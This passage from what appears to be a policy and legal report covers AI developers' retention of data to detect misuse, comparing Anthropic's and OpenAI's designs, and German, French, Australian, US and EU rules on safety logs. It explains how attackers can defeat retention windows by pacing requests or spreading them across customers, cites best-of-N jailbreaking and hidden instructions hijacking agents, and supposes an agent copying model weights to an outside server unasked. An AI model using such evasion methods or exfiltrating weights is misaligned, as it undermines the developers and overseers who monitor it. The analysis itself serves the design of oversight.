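Human review was a harder problem. Many customers told Anthropic that only their own staff could read suspicious conversations, because strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Better paperwork does not always solve this. Under EU market-abuse rules, for instance, a company planning a takeover must keep a list of the people working for it who have access to inside information. If a reviewer at the AI developer opened a flagged draft of the offer, he might belong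 on that list, but the company would not know he had read it.

### Why a check on each request is not enough

A request to a model usually includes the conversation so far, so a real-time check can follow a conversation as it develops, but it can miss patterns that span several conversations or accounts. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the model's safeguards. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also mentions attackers who coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research.

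Some invented numbers show how a retention window helps. Suppose a classifier gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The developer flags an account when the scores of its related requests within the window add up to at least 100. If request $i$ arrives on day $t_i$ with score $s_i$, the total on day $t$ for a window of $W$ days is

$$S_W(t) = \sum_{t-W < t_i \le t} s_i.$$

With a retention window of 0 days, the developer keeps nothing and sees only the score of the current request. Suppose a criminal steals the login of an employee at a manufacturing company and uses the company's AI account to prepare an extortion attack.

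| Day | Request | Window of 0 days | Window of 7 days | Window of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known faults in an old file server | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | How staff reach that server from home | 25 | 45 | 45 |
| 12 | What security software records about logins | 20 | 20 | 65 |
| 16 | A script that copies many files | 25 | 45 | 90 |
| 24 | A way to encrypt a large folder | 15 | 15 | **105** |
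| 27 | A firm letter demanding payment | 30 | 45 | **135** |

No single request scores more than 30, and the seven-day total never exceeds 45. The 30-day total passes the threshold on day 24, three days before the criminal asks for the letter.

If the developer kept no data and lowered its threshold instead, it would have to flag every request that scores 20 or more to catch this attack at the first request. If one legitimate request in 200 scored that high, a customer that sent a million requests a day would set off 5,000 flags daily.

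A patient attacker can defeat any fixed window. If each of his requests scores 25, he can send three per window without reaching 100. A plan that needs 60 such requests then takes 20 batches sent one window apart, which is 133 days with a seven-day window and 570 days with a 30-day window. With no window, he can finish in an afternoon. The delay matters most for attacks that use AI agents, since these can involve very many requests.

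For this calculation, the developer needs only the scores, the dates, the account and a label that connects related requests, so it could delete the text. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system has to retain some information to detect behaviour over time, and that the developers disagree about how much raw content they need beyond the signals.

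But an old score reflects only what the classifier could recognise at the time, so it is little help against a new kind of attack. Text also helps clear innocent people. An IT administrator who was moving files to a new server and chasing an unpaid invoice might have sent all six requests in the table. Someone would have to read what he wrote or know his job to tell him from the criminal.

### The retention dispute of 2026

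Anthropic introduced its 30-day minimum on 9 June 2026 for two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model. Fable has additional safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology, and is generally available, while only approved partners can use Mythos. The rule applied even to customers who reached the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. It changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. Organisations with ZDR could keep using older models on the old terms, or switch on retention in a separate workspace to use the new ones.

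Many of these organisations, especially in regulated industries, told Anthropic that they had difficulty using a model with retention. The company had predicted in an August risk report, quoted by Axios, that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. It nevertheless called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

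On 19 August, its main competitor, OpenAI, announced that it would continue to offer ZDR for its frontier models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), a system meant to find patterns across requests without letting OpenAI's staff read the requests.

Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September together with Fable 5.1. It had consulted every US bank that regulators consider systemically important worldwide. Those talks probably began before OpenAI's announcement two weeks earlier, so EFS may not have been a response to it, despite the timing. Customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but they can keep it in their own cloud accounts, The Stack reported.

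Until EFS is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with ordinary ZDR. According to Anthropic, this temporary option is mainly for customers' internal business applications, though some products built on Claude may extend it to their eligible business customers. Real-time classifiers still check all traffic, and Anthropic can withdraw the option, for example after misuse.

This option is hard to reconcile with the claim that retention is essential. Anthropic may have concluded that the risk was tolerable for customers it had vetted, or it may have feared losing them. It reports "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse, including the theft of business customers' login details, but its announcement gives no figure for attacks that real-time checks missed and stored logs later revealed. The reasoning behind a retention window is sound, but outsiders cannot tell from the announcement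 how much the 30 days contributed in practice.

Both companies were still rolling out their systems in stages in the autumn. OpenAI began on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a buyers' guide from the consultancy Convective. By late November OpenAI listed ZDR with PSP as an option in its developer documentation, which also cites the technical white paper it had promised for September. Anthropic was further behind. Its help page still said then that EFS would arrive in phases from the autumn, and completing its request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, does not guarantee access. At least some of Anthropic's customers were therefore probably still using the temporary ZDR option, under which nobody keeps a window of text for Anthropic's systems to search.

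### How the two designs work

The table shows what happens to a suspicious exchange in each system, from storage to review. The OpenAI entries describe its version for customers with ZDR, and the Anthropic entries apply to a customer that has chosen all the optional protections.

| Step | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Which text is stored | Exchanges that a classifier refers or a sampling rule selects | Data from a rolling window of traffic |
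| Where it is stored | The customer's own cloud storage | The customer's own cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | The customer can hold a key without which OpenAI cannot decrypt the text | The customer |
| What analyses it | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's automated systems |
| What signal leaves | The category and severity of the alert go to OpenAI, and the full alert to the customer | The flag goes to the customer |
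| Who reviews a flag | The customer's staff, while OpenAI decides whether to act against the account | The customer's staff, with no need for review by Anthropic's employees |

As Convective describes PSP, the system encrypts selected prompts and responses and writes them to the customer's storage, where they stay for 30 days. The customer must not set its storage to delete them sooner. OpenAI keeps an index of where each item is stored, but no copy of the text.

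Selective storage protects more privacy but may lose weak signals. In the invented attack on the manufacturer, if the classifier referred only requests that score at least 25, the system would store the requests from days 5, 16 and 27. Their scores add up to 80, which is too low to raise a flag, so the system would miss the attack unless the sampling rule happened to pick enough of the other requests. A system that stored all traffic for 30 days would catch it. The effectiveness of selective storage therefore depends heavily on how low OpenAI sets the referral threshold.

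A customer's control over storage could also weaken EFS if the customer keeps the data too briefly. The Stack reports that customers will store the data under their own retention policies. If that allowed a customer to keep it for only seven days, the attack would go unnoticed there too.

Encrypted text must be decrypted before an automated system can analyse it, so a customer that holds its own key must still let the developer's software use that key. According to Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*, which covers data that Anthropic stores, a customer can audit how its key is used and withdraw access. A dishonest customer could therefore stop the monitoring by withdrawing access, although the developer could then suspend the customer's service.

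Technical methods can show a customer that software uses the text only as promised. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, discusses confidential computing and remote attestation. Confidential computing processes data inside protected hardware that even the machine's owner cannot look into, and remote attestation lets an outsider verify which program is running there. Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved problems. A safety team wants to change its classifier whenever attackers change their methods, but each change means the customer has to trust or verify a new program.

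Both designs remove much of the paperwork that customers complained about, because the text stays with a cloud company they already use. The developer still has a legal role, since its software processes the text. The customer also takes on new duties. A European bank must now justify the 30 days of records under the GDPR's storage limitation principle, and if the bank is sued, a court could order it to preserve or produce them. Gogia told CBINEWS that ZDR only moves the burden of forensic work to the customer. In his view, PSP detects abuse but does not give a business a forensic record.

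### What OpenAI may keep despite ZDR

Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception to ZDR. OpenAI scans images and files when customers submit them. If its classifier flags an image as possible abuse material, the company keeps it for a person to review, even if the customer has ZDR or uses PSP. The law requires providers to report such material and to preserve what they report.

This exception can expose confidential images to a reviewer at OpenAI. A classifier might flag a paediatrician's photograph of an injury, for example, or evidence that a defence lawyer has uploaded for a client's trial. Secrecy duties evidently do not stop hospitals and law firms from using a service with such an exception, at least when the exception is narrow and based on a statute.

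OpenAI has also reserved the right to make a particular model ineligible for ZDR, after written notice to the customer, and to keep that customer's encrypted text on its own infrastructure. People may read this text only if the law requires it. OpenAI can also impose what it calls Safety Retention if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". Its staff may then read content that its classifiers have flagged.

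### When the suspect works for the customer

Both designs work best when the customer wants to catch the attacker. The manufacturer would want to know that someone had stolen an employee's login, and its security team could find out within minutes whether the employee had sent the requests. The German bank would also want to catch a clerk who used the agent to send refunds to himself, because it would be losing the money, and it knows his duties better than any reviewer at the developer.

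The designs are much weaker if the person who receives the flag is involved in the misuse. If two founders set up a biotechnology company to produce a dangerous pathogen, EFS would send the flag to one of them. Anthropic's announcement mentions no parallel alert to its own staff, so Anthropic's main protection would be the real-time classifiers, which can still block individual requests.

PSP is stronger in this case because OpenAI learns the category and severity of the alert and can close the account. But OpenAI cannot see what the founders asked. The founders might appeal, say they are developing a vaccine, and offer a selection of harmless prompts as proof. OpenAI's index should show that other records exist, and OpenAI could refuse to reopen the account until it has seen them, but it could not force the founders to hand them over.

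OpenAI would also find it hard to tell the authorities. It would struggle to rely on the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act, because a category with a severity rating is weak evidence of an emergency. It would also struggle to meet any duty to report a serious incident, because the founders would hold the details. It could impose Safety Retention and read what its classifiers flag from then on, but the founders would receive notice in advance.

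Selecting customers carefully reduces this danger. Both companies limit ZDR to customers they consider eligible, and a large bank with its own supervisors is less likely to be a front for a weapons project than an unknown start-up. A developer could refuse ZDR to small laboratories or require them to accept outside review of serious flags. Screening is harder when a software company builds a product on the model and extends ZDR to its own clients, because the developer may know little about those clients.

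### When the pattern spans several customers

Suppose the criminal in the invented example has stolen logins at three companies instead of one. He sends the first two requests through the first company, the next two through the second and the last two through the third. Each company's 30-day total is 45, although the combined total is still 135. If the systems analyse each company's records separately, nobody receives a flag, however long each company keeps its records.

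The developer runs the detection software for all three companies, so it could in principle compare their records. Both Anthropic and OpenAI cite attacks spread across several accounts as a reason for their systems, but neither company promised in its announcement to compare customers' records. A bank might well object to software reading its records to investigate somebody else's problem.

The designs differ more if each customer does receive a flag. If the attacker sends the same hidden instruction to 40 banks, OpenAI would see 40 alerts of the same category within a few days under PSP, and could warn every customer even without knowing the instruction's wording. Under EFS, the flags would go to 40 separate security teams, which would have to work out the connection among themselves. Large banks already exchange warnings about attacks, and the security chiefs of the biggest US banks belong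 to the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, which helped Anthropic design EFS. A small law firm or a rural hospital may have no such group.

Developers could also keep a numerical summary of each request, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so a developer could recognise the same instruction at many banks even if the attacker reworded it each time. But researchers have reconstructed short texts almost word for word from embeddings, so customers with secrecy duties might object to developers keeping embeddings as much as to their keeping the text itself.

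## Labour law: when an agent's log is also a log of an employee

Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards both send stored text and alerts to the customer. This eases the secrecy problem, but the customer usually employs the person who used the agent. An employer can learn a lot about how that person works from these records, so labour law applies to them.

At the German bank, the log of the fee complaint shows when the employee started the task, what he asked for, how often he had to correct the agent and whether the customer accepted the refund. From a year of such logs, the bank could work out how many complaints each employee settles per hour and who starts late on Mondays, even if it kept them only to detect attacks. CMS's *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI* gives a similar example. When Microsoft's Copilot assistant writes the minutes of a meeting, they show who said what,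 so others can trace each participant's behaviour.

### Co-determination in Germany

Employees in Germany can elect a works council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff who are entitled to vote. On certain matters the council has a right of co-determination, so the employer needs its agreement before introducing a measure. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council this right over the introduction and use of any technical device "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance" of staff.

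The Federal Labour Court, Germany's highest court for employment disputes, has long held that this rule covers any device suitable for monitoring employees, as Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer* explains. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung*, a guide by Gehrmann, Holdampf-Wendel and colleagues (2026) for the industry association Bitkom, adds that the employer's intention to use the device this way is irrelevant. Any log that links an agent's work to a named user is therefore very likely to need the council's agreement, even though the rule, read literally, would exclude a safety log that the bank designs to watch the agent.

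A safety purpose does not exempt the employer. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a company in Germany used camera images to check whether staff were keeping a safe distance from each other, and sent the files abroad, where they were anonymised. A labour court held that this breached the works council's rights, according to IOE's *Germany labour court decision on video surveillance for distance monitoring during COVID-19*. The company was in breach even though the images were later anonymised, and a bank that replaced names with codes after collecting the logs would probably be in breach too.

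Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) describes the risks for an employer that introduces a system without the works council's agreement. The council can ask a court for an injunction to stop the introduction or suspend a system that is already running. A court may also decide that employees did not have to follow instructions based on the system. A newly elected council can claim its rights over existing systems, so it can also challenge a log that was set up before the council existed.

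The council can use its veto to delay safety monitoring and win conditions, but it cannot block monitoring forever. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides, and its decision replaces the agreement. Each side appoints the same number of members, and an independent chair votes only if the first vote is tied. The employer pays for the committee and usually for an outside expert, who counts as necessary under the Act whenever the council has to assess AI. Courts have indicated that an employer may act before there is an agreement or decision only in an extreme emergency, such as a fire, so the discovery of a new kind of attack on agents would hardly be enough.

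A works council has no co-determination right over a measure that legislation already prescribes, which makes safety logging easier. Once the AI Act's logging duties take effect, a bank with a high-risk system will not need the council's agreement to keep the required log. It will still need agreement on what the law leaves open, such as who may read the log and whether it includes complete prompts.

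The other limit concerns deletion. Gehrmann and colleagues report that works councils often ask for rules on deletion periods and storage locations, but that a regional labour court in Hesse held in December 2024 that data protection law falls outside section 87(1) no. 6. A council therefore probably cannot use its right under that provision to impose a short retention period on data protection grounds, though an employer may still offer one to get an agreement sooner.

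Employers and unions disagree about whether the right should be this broad. Bitkom (2023) asked legislators to limit it to data that employers use to monitor behaviour or performance. A safety log that nobody used to judge employees would then need no agreement, but employees would have to trust the employer not to start using it that way later. In *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026), the trade union confederation DGB called for new rules on co-determination and AI. According to Covington, the governing coalition wanted in July 2026 to make it easier and faster to introduce AI at work while respecting works councils' rights, and expected employers' associations and unions to develop proposals.

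### The Hamburg decision on ChatGPT

The Hamburg Labour Court issued the first German court decision on co-determination and generative AI in January 2024. According to Fingerle and Schubert (2024), the works council of a global medical technology manufacturer had asked for an injunction against the use of ChatGPT and similar tools. The company let employees use them voluntarily, through private accounts and at their own expense, and had published guidelines on its intranet.

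The court rejected the request. It treated the guidelines as instructions on how to do the work, which do not require the council's agreement. It also found that the company could not monitor anyone through ChatGPT. As Loschelder's *ArbG Hamburg* (2024) explains, the company received no report of which employee used the tool, when, for how long or for what. Employment Law Worldview's *Does permitting the use of AI in employment call the works council* notes that any duty on employees to disclose when they had used AI for their work made no difference, because such disclosure is not a function of the device.

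Private accounts were decisive because only the employee and OpenAI held the records. With company accounts, the employer could have looked up the same information, and Employment Law Worldview expects that at least part of the decision would have gone the other way. Loschelder gives the same warning about Copilot, which is usually built into office software that the employer controls. The browser is a technical device too, but SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2024) notes that a group-wide works agreement already covered it. The ruling was also a first-instance decision in urgent proceedings, so other courts need not follow it.

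The decision creates a perverse incentive, because an employer that provides an agent and logs its use must negotiate with the works council, while one that tells employees to open private accounts can start the next day. The second employer has no record if something goes wrong, and its business data goes to consumer services that don't offer zero data retention.

The German bank could not take this route, because it must control which suppliers receive its customers' data. The incentive is also weaker for agents than for chatbots, since an agent that reads customer files and pays refunds needs access to the employer's systems. The incentive is stronger in a small firm where people paste text into a chatbot. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) reports a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, which found that 78% of people who used AI at work brought their own tools.

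### Consultation in France, notice in Australia and the United States

French law requires employers to consult employees' representatives but does not require their agreement. Canale and Soulis list three rules. An employer may not use a device to collect personal information about an employee unless it has told the employee about the device beforehand. In firms with at least 50 employees, the employer must inform and consult the works council before introducing means of monitoring employees' activity. An employer may limit employees' rights only where the kind of work justifies it, and the limit must be proportionate to its purpose.

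A French works council normally has one month to give its opinion, or two if it calls in an expert, and the employer can go ahead even if the opinion is negative. An employer that starts before the consultation is over can lose more time than it would have by waiting. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre suspended a company's new AI tools until the consultation was complete, although the company described their use as a pilot.

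In the Australian state of New South Wales, the Workplace Surveillance Act 2005 covers software that records what employees do on a computer. The employer must normally give employees 14 days' written notice of how the surveillance works, when it starts and whether it is continuous. It must also have a policy on computer surveillance that employees know about. It can monitor them secretly only if it suspects unlawful activity at work and a magistrate gives permission. The Act allows the employer to use the records for legitimate purposes related to employment, so it does little to stop an employer from later using safety logs to judge performance.

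New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to give notice of electronic monitoring. In New York, an employer must tell new employees in writing, obtain their acknowledgement and display the notice at work. The maximum penalty is $500 for a first offence and rises to $3,000 for the third and any later offence. New York's law exempts processes that only manage the type or volume of email or internet use, do not target a particular person, and serve solely to maintain or protect the computer system. A log of each employee's prompts goes beyond this exemption, so an employer should give the notice.

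| Place | What the employer must do first | What employees or their representatives can do | Effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Reach agreement with the works council, if there is one | Block the log until they agree or a committee decides | Temporary veto |
| France | Tell employees, and consult the works council in firms with at least 50 employees | Ask a court to suspend the log until the consultation is complete | Delay |
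| New South Wales | Give 14 days' written notice and have a policy | Object if the notice is missing or wrong | Formality with a short wait |
| New York, Connecticut, Delaware | Give written notice | Complain if there was no notice | Formality |

This ranking covers only procedure. An employer in France can consult everyone and still breach the proportionality rule, as the fine against Amazon France Logistique illustrates. The German bank must also satisfy the GDPR, whatever its works council accepts.

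### A detector for unapproved agents

Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, an open-source program that looks for unapproved AI agents on a company's Windows laptops without examining any content. Every hour, it reads the list of running programs, their network connections, the domain names the laptop recently looked up, traces of programs that ran earlier, installed software and some settings. It compares these with a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 entries for AI services.

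Agent Detector also has to find agents that employees wrote themselves, which have no product name. It looks for a program that both communicates with an AI model and starts a command shell, which lets it run commands on the laptop. Behaviour alone is too ambiguous, because ordinary programming tools also connect to the internet and run commands. The tests therefore included "behavioural twins", which ran the same scripts as the test agents but contacted services unrelated to AI. Two simple rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin. Agent Detector flagged none of them and found all 12 test agents in most runs.

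The small test used artificial agents on one workstation and ran shortly after each agent had started. In practice, the detector can miss an agent that runs between two hourly scans, and a single scan detected an intermittently active agent only about a third of the time.

By design, the detector leaves much of the available information unread, including prompts, conversations and the contents of files. If an agent keeps a folder of past sessions, the detector records only when the folder last changed. Before recording a command line, it removes any passwords and keys it recognises. To find some settings, it briefly reads the memory of other programs, but it keeps only the address of the AI service and the names of variables that hold keys. Reading that memory can raise separate questions under device-access law.

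It also ignores connections from browsers, leaving those to the company's network controls. If an employee used ChatGPT in a browser, as in the Hamburg case, that connection alone would therefore not put him in the results.

When the detector finds an unapproved agent, the employee sees a notice with the company's AI policy and must acknowledge it. According to the paper, this acknowledgement is not consent, because an employee is rarely free to refuse an employer. The paper contrasts the notice with Microsoft's guidance for its own detection tool, under which "end users are not notified or affected".

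For a company in France, they set out the legal steps before deployment. It should:

- identify a legal basis under the GDPR, typically its legitimate interest in securing its systems
- update its AI policy and tell employees about the detector
- consult the works council, if the company has at least 50 employees
- add the detector to its record of data processing and assess the effects on employees' rights
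- decide how long to keep the results and who may search them.

The detector also has a silent mode for trial periods, in which it reports to the company without showing notices on the laptop. The planned field study would use this mode only after employees have been informed and consulted. The order matters because a general announcement before the trial can satisfy the French notice rule, but a notice on the laptop after the first scan would come too late.

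Labour law still applies to the detector even though it leaves out content. The authors acknowledge that hourly results add up to a timeline of when a person works with an agent. In Germany, such a timeline would almost certainly require the works council's agreement. The detector is also of limited use after an attack. It could show that an unapproved agent was running on a bank employee's laptop, but not that the agent had followed a hidden instruction in a customer's letter. It is best suited to finding agents that a company should log properly or remove.

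### When an AI developer monitors its own staff

AI developers also use agents in their own research, sometimes with models they have not released. The logs matter for frontier oversight because these agents may write training code or have access to the company's most valuable files. They also contain an unusual amount of information about colleagues. If an agent reads a team's chat channel to find out why an experiment failed, its log may include messages from researchers who never used the agent, such as a complaint about a manager, a discussion of pay or a plan to report a safety concern to a regulator.

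A developer that gives the same agent to staff in New York, Sydney, Paris and Munich and wants to log every session faces different requirements in each city. In New York, it can give notice and start logging as soon as new employees have acknowledged it. In Sydney, it must wait two weeks. In Paris, it must complete the consultation first if its French company is large enough. In Munich, it needs an agreement if the employees have elected a works council. The worst option for safety would be to give the Munich staff the agent immediately with the log switched off. The developer can instead negotiate about the agent and its log together, and delay the agent in Munich until both are ready.

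Keeping the logs in the United States would not avoid German law, because the Works Constitution Act applies to workplaces in Germany wherever the server is. Nor can an employer escape co-determination just by having another company run the monitoring. In 2004 the Federal Labour Court held that a works council had a say when employees had to use a fingerprint scanner at a customer's premises, although the customer operated the device. The same reasoning could apply to the German bank if it requires its employees to use an agent whose logs only the developer holds. The Hamburg decision suggests otherwise where the employer has no access to the logs, but the employees in that case used the tool voluntarily through their own accounts.

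A developer also cannot honestly promise that its safety team will never examine employees' conduct. If an agent copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to an outside server, there are at least three possible explanations: the agent did it without being asked, it followed an instruction that an attacker planted in a file, or a researcher told it to. Investigators need the researcher's prompt to tell these apart, so they may end up investigating the researcher as well as the agent.

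Replacing names with codes gives little protection in such a workplace. A reviewer who works in the same building may recognise a colleague by her experiment or writing style. Automated checks can reduce this problem by limiting how many conversations people read. The developer can also keep a researcher's managers out of the review and assign flagged sessions to someone from another office.

### How a works agreement can keep logs and restrict their use

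Employees have good reason to worry about safety logs even if their employer sincerely introduces them for safety. A later manager may use the logs to find out who needs the most attempts to get a usable answer, or to compare employees' output before choosing whom to dismiss. The figures could also be misleading, because an employee who handles the hardest complaints will correct the agent more often than one who handles easy ones.

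Fear of such comparisons can also harm safety. In a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in several countries, which Canale and Soulis cite, 61% said they had avoided revealing when they used AI. They may have had reasons other than fear of monitoring, but employees who expect their employer to judge them by the official agent's log have a motive to use a private agent that nobody monitors.

A works agreement can address this by allowing the log but prohibiting some of its uses. One model is the *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI* from RUB/IGM, a joint office of Ruhr University Bochum and the metalworkers' union IG Metall. Under section 10, the employer may not use data from AI systems to monitor behaviour or performance, or to support measures such as poor appraisals and formal warnings. It may store personal data for as long as a specific, legitimate purpose requires. It must reverse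 any action it takes against an employee based on information it obtained in breach of the agreement.

An employer that copied this model word for word would have trouble investigating an incident. The model allows collected data and analyses to be used only for planning the AI application and controlling its time and costs, which does not clearly include looking for attacks. It also forbids checks without the works council's participation. If the bank's agent started sending refunds to a stranger at three in the morning, the security team would have to investigate before a council member could arrive. The bank would have to add safety investigations to the permitted purposes and allow urgent access, with a report to the council the next day.

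Such limits can be detailed, as in an older agreement about cameras that a conciliation board drew up for an employer trying to identify culprits among its staff. According to Mondaq's *Spying on employees in the workplace*, the equipment for adjusting the cameras was in a safe that needed two keys, one held by the employer and one by the works council. The employer had to tell employees about the cameras and to delete recordings within 60 days unless it needed them as evidence.

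Software can apply the two-key rule to a log. The system encrypts the stored text with a key $k$ and splits that key into two random-looking strings, $a$ for the employer and $b$ for the works council, so that

$$k = a \oplus b.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means comparing the strings bit by bit and writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Neither string alone reveals anything about $k$, so neither side can read the log without the other. Automated checks can still examine each request before the system encrypts it. To allow access during the incident at three in the morning, a trusted third person, such as the company's data protection officer, could hold a spare copy of $b$ and record every use of it.

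For the German bank, a workable agreement could combine these ideas:

| Question | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| What may the bank record? | Complete sessions of the agent, including prompts and tool calls |
| What may it look for? | Attacks, dangerous errors by the agent, and serious misuse such as theft |
| What may it not do? | Rank employees, measure their speed or use ordinary mistakes against them |
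| Who may open a session? | Two named reviewers after an alert, with the council's key or the emergency copy |
| How long does it keep the text? | 30 days, or longer for sessions that belong to an open investigation |
| How does the council check? | It receives a list of every session that someone opened, with the reason |

The exception for serious misuse could reasonably require a specific suspicion of serious wrongdoing, recorded before anyone opens the session. A broader exception covering any breach of company policy would let the bank punish an employee for a private question to the agent, and the ban on judging performance would mean little. If the exception were narrower and covered only proven crimes, nobody could open the log to find out whether a crime had taken place.

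The works council can enforce such limits while the employee still has his job, but the limits may not help him after a dismissal. Gehrmann and colleagues report that, under a Federal Labour Court decision of June 2023, an employer and a works council cannot validly agree to keep evidence out of court. If the bank broke the agreement and found that an employee had stolen refunds, a court could still consider the log. The court can exclude evidence because of a breach of data protection law, but not solely because the bank breached the works agreement. Technical limits are valuable because the bank cannot produce records of ordinary sessions that it has deleted or cannot decrypt.

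Few firms seem to have negotiated rules this detailed. In a German survey that RUB/IGM cites, the share of firms with specific rules on AI rose from 2% in 2024 to 13% in 2025. Another finding suggests that negotiation can help employers, as employees accepted AI more readily in firms where management regularly involved the works council. However, those firms also tended to be larger and to work in different industries.

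## Device and computer-access law: looking inside equipment that belongs to someone else

An agent that runs on a laptop, phone or household robot leaves records there that its developer does not automatically receive. To collect them, the developer needs access to a machine that belongs to someone else. Outside researchers often need access to the developer's machines, because the system they want to check runs there. The EU's rule on access to devices, surveillance-device statutes, and laws against hacking and breaking digital locks all restrict such access.

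### The EU's consent rule

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive is the reason European websites ask about cookies, but it covers much more. Hunton's *EDPB Publishes Guidelines to Clarify Scope of EU Cookie Notice and Consent* quotes the rule that storing information on a user's device, or "gaining of access to information already stored" there, requires informed consent. A company does not need consent if the sole purpose is to transmit a communication, or if the access is strictly necessary for an online service the user explicitly requested. Article 5(3) has no exception for security or for a company's legitimate interests, so a developer cannot use the balancing test that supports most safety logging under the GDPR. In *Planet49* (2019), the Court of Justice held that the rule applies even to information that is not personal data.

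The EDPB (2023) adopted guidelines on the rule's technical scope that also address information a device processes locally. They define "storage", "information" and "access" very broadly, and Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (2023) warns that this may have unintended consequences. Under the guidelines, information held only briefly in a computer's working memory counts as stored, and a company gains access when its software tells the device to send information back. The law firm Freshfields points out that the rule also applies to smart devices that did not exist when the EU adopted the directive more than two decades ago.

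### Safety records from a laptop

Suppose the German bank's agent runs on the employee's laptop while its model runs on the developer's servers. The agent opens the customer's letter and sends the text to the model. The model can't deal with the complaint without the text, so accessing it on the laptop is very likely strictly necessary for the service. If the developer keeps a copy of what it receives, it needs a justification under the GDPR, but it doesn't have to access the laptop again.

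A strict regulator could still object that safety monitoring is a second purpose. In a 2012 opinion, the EU's data protection authorities said that a cookie with several purposes is exempt from consent only if each purpose would be exempt on its own. The objection seems weak here, because the agent would have to send the letter anyway.

Collecting a record of what the agent does locally is harder to justify, because the agent can finish its task without uploading one. Suppose it runs a script that deletes 200 files from the laptop and reports only "cleanup complete" to the model. The developer's log then contains those two words, but a safety team would want the list of commands and files.

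The developer could argue that anyone who requests an agent is requesting one that does not destroy their files. The 2012 opinion gives this some support, since it exempts cookies that protect a service the user requested, for example by counting failed logins, but not cookies that protect other services. By analogy, the developer has a fair case for collecting a record that protects the employee's own files, but would almost certainly need consent to collect a record that helps detect weapons research.

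The developer can ask for consent when the employee installs the agent, but an attacker could withdraw it, as under the GDPR. If the developer supplies the agent only to people who consent, a regulator may find that they did not consent freely. The directive also refers to the consent of the "subscriber or user" without settling whose wishes prevail if they disagree. At work, the bank might consent as the subscriber that pays for the connection while the employee refuses as the user.

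The detector that Canale and Soulis built to find unapproved agents on company laptops raises the same question. It reads settings and other information stored on the laptop and reports to the employer, although the employee neither requested it nor consented to it. An employer in the EU would probably have to argue that, as the subscriber, it can give that consent itself.

### What the pending reform would change

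In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the rule as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. According to Taylor Wessing's *The EC's Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025), the rule for personal data on devices would move into the GDPR, and companies would no longer need consent to measure their own audience or to protect the security of a service or device. The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, preferred to leave the rule where it is. According to the Council's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), several governments feared that companies would face two sets of rules depending on the type of information.

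EU governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Their position contains a closed list of six purposes that need no consent, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). One of them is the technical security of the service or device (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). The European Parliament will probably not adopt its position until February 2027, and member states would have 24 months from the law's entry into force to change their national rules. Even if Parliament and the Council agreed by mid-2027, the new exception might not apply everywhere until mid-2029.

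The Commission's proposal would exempt access that is necessary for "maintaining or restoring the security" of a service the user requested, or of the device used for it. If a hidden instruction hijacked the bank's agent, the developer could plausibly rely on this exemption to fetch the list of commands from the laptop. It could hardly rely on it to access the laptop of the man who asked about growing bacteria, because his questions threaten neither his laptop nor the service. The exemption would therefore help most in cases where the user would probably have consented to the monitoring anyway.

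The exception could turn out even narrower. In an explanatory recital to a May 2026 draft, the Council of the EU (2026) discusses it only in terms of security updates. These must be strictly necessary and must not change how the software works, and users must be told about each one in advance and be able to turn off automatic installation. If the final law keeps this recital, a developer could install a security patch without consent but might need consent to collect a log. In the same draft, the Council says the rules should apply regardless of who owns the device, which would make it harder for an employer to rely on its ownership of the laptop.

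In June the presidency, which leads the governments' negotiations, added a separate exception for preventing fraud, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). This would have helped a bank investigate why its agent had sent a refund to a stranger. Fraud prevention is not one of the six purposes that KIberblick lists for October, so the bank would have to treat the fraud as a security problem.

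The governments' text also allows companies to rely on legitimate interests when they process personal data to develop or operate AI. This would make safety logging easier to justify under the GDPR but probably would not remove the need for consent to access a device. The Commission's version of the provision expressly excluded cases where another law requires consent.

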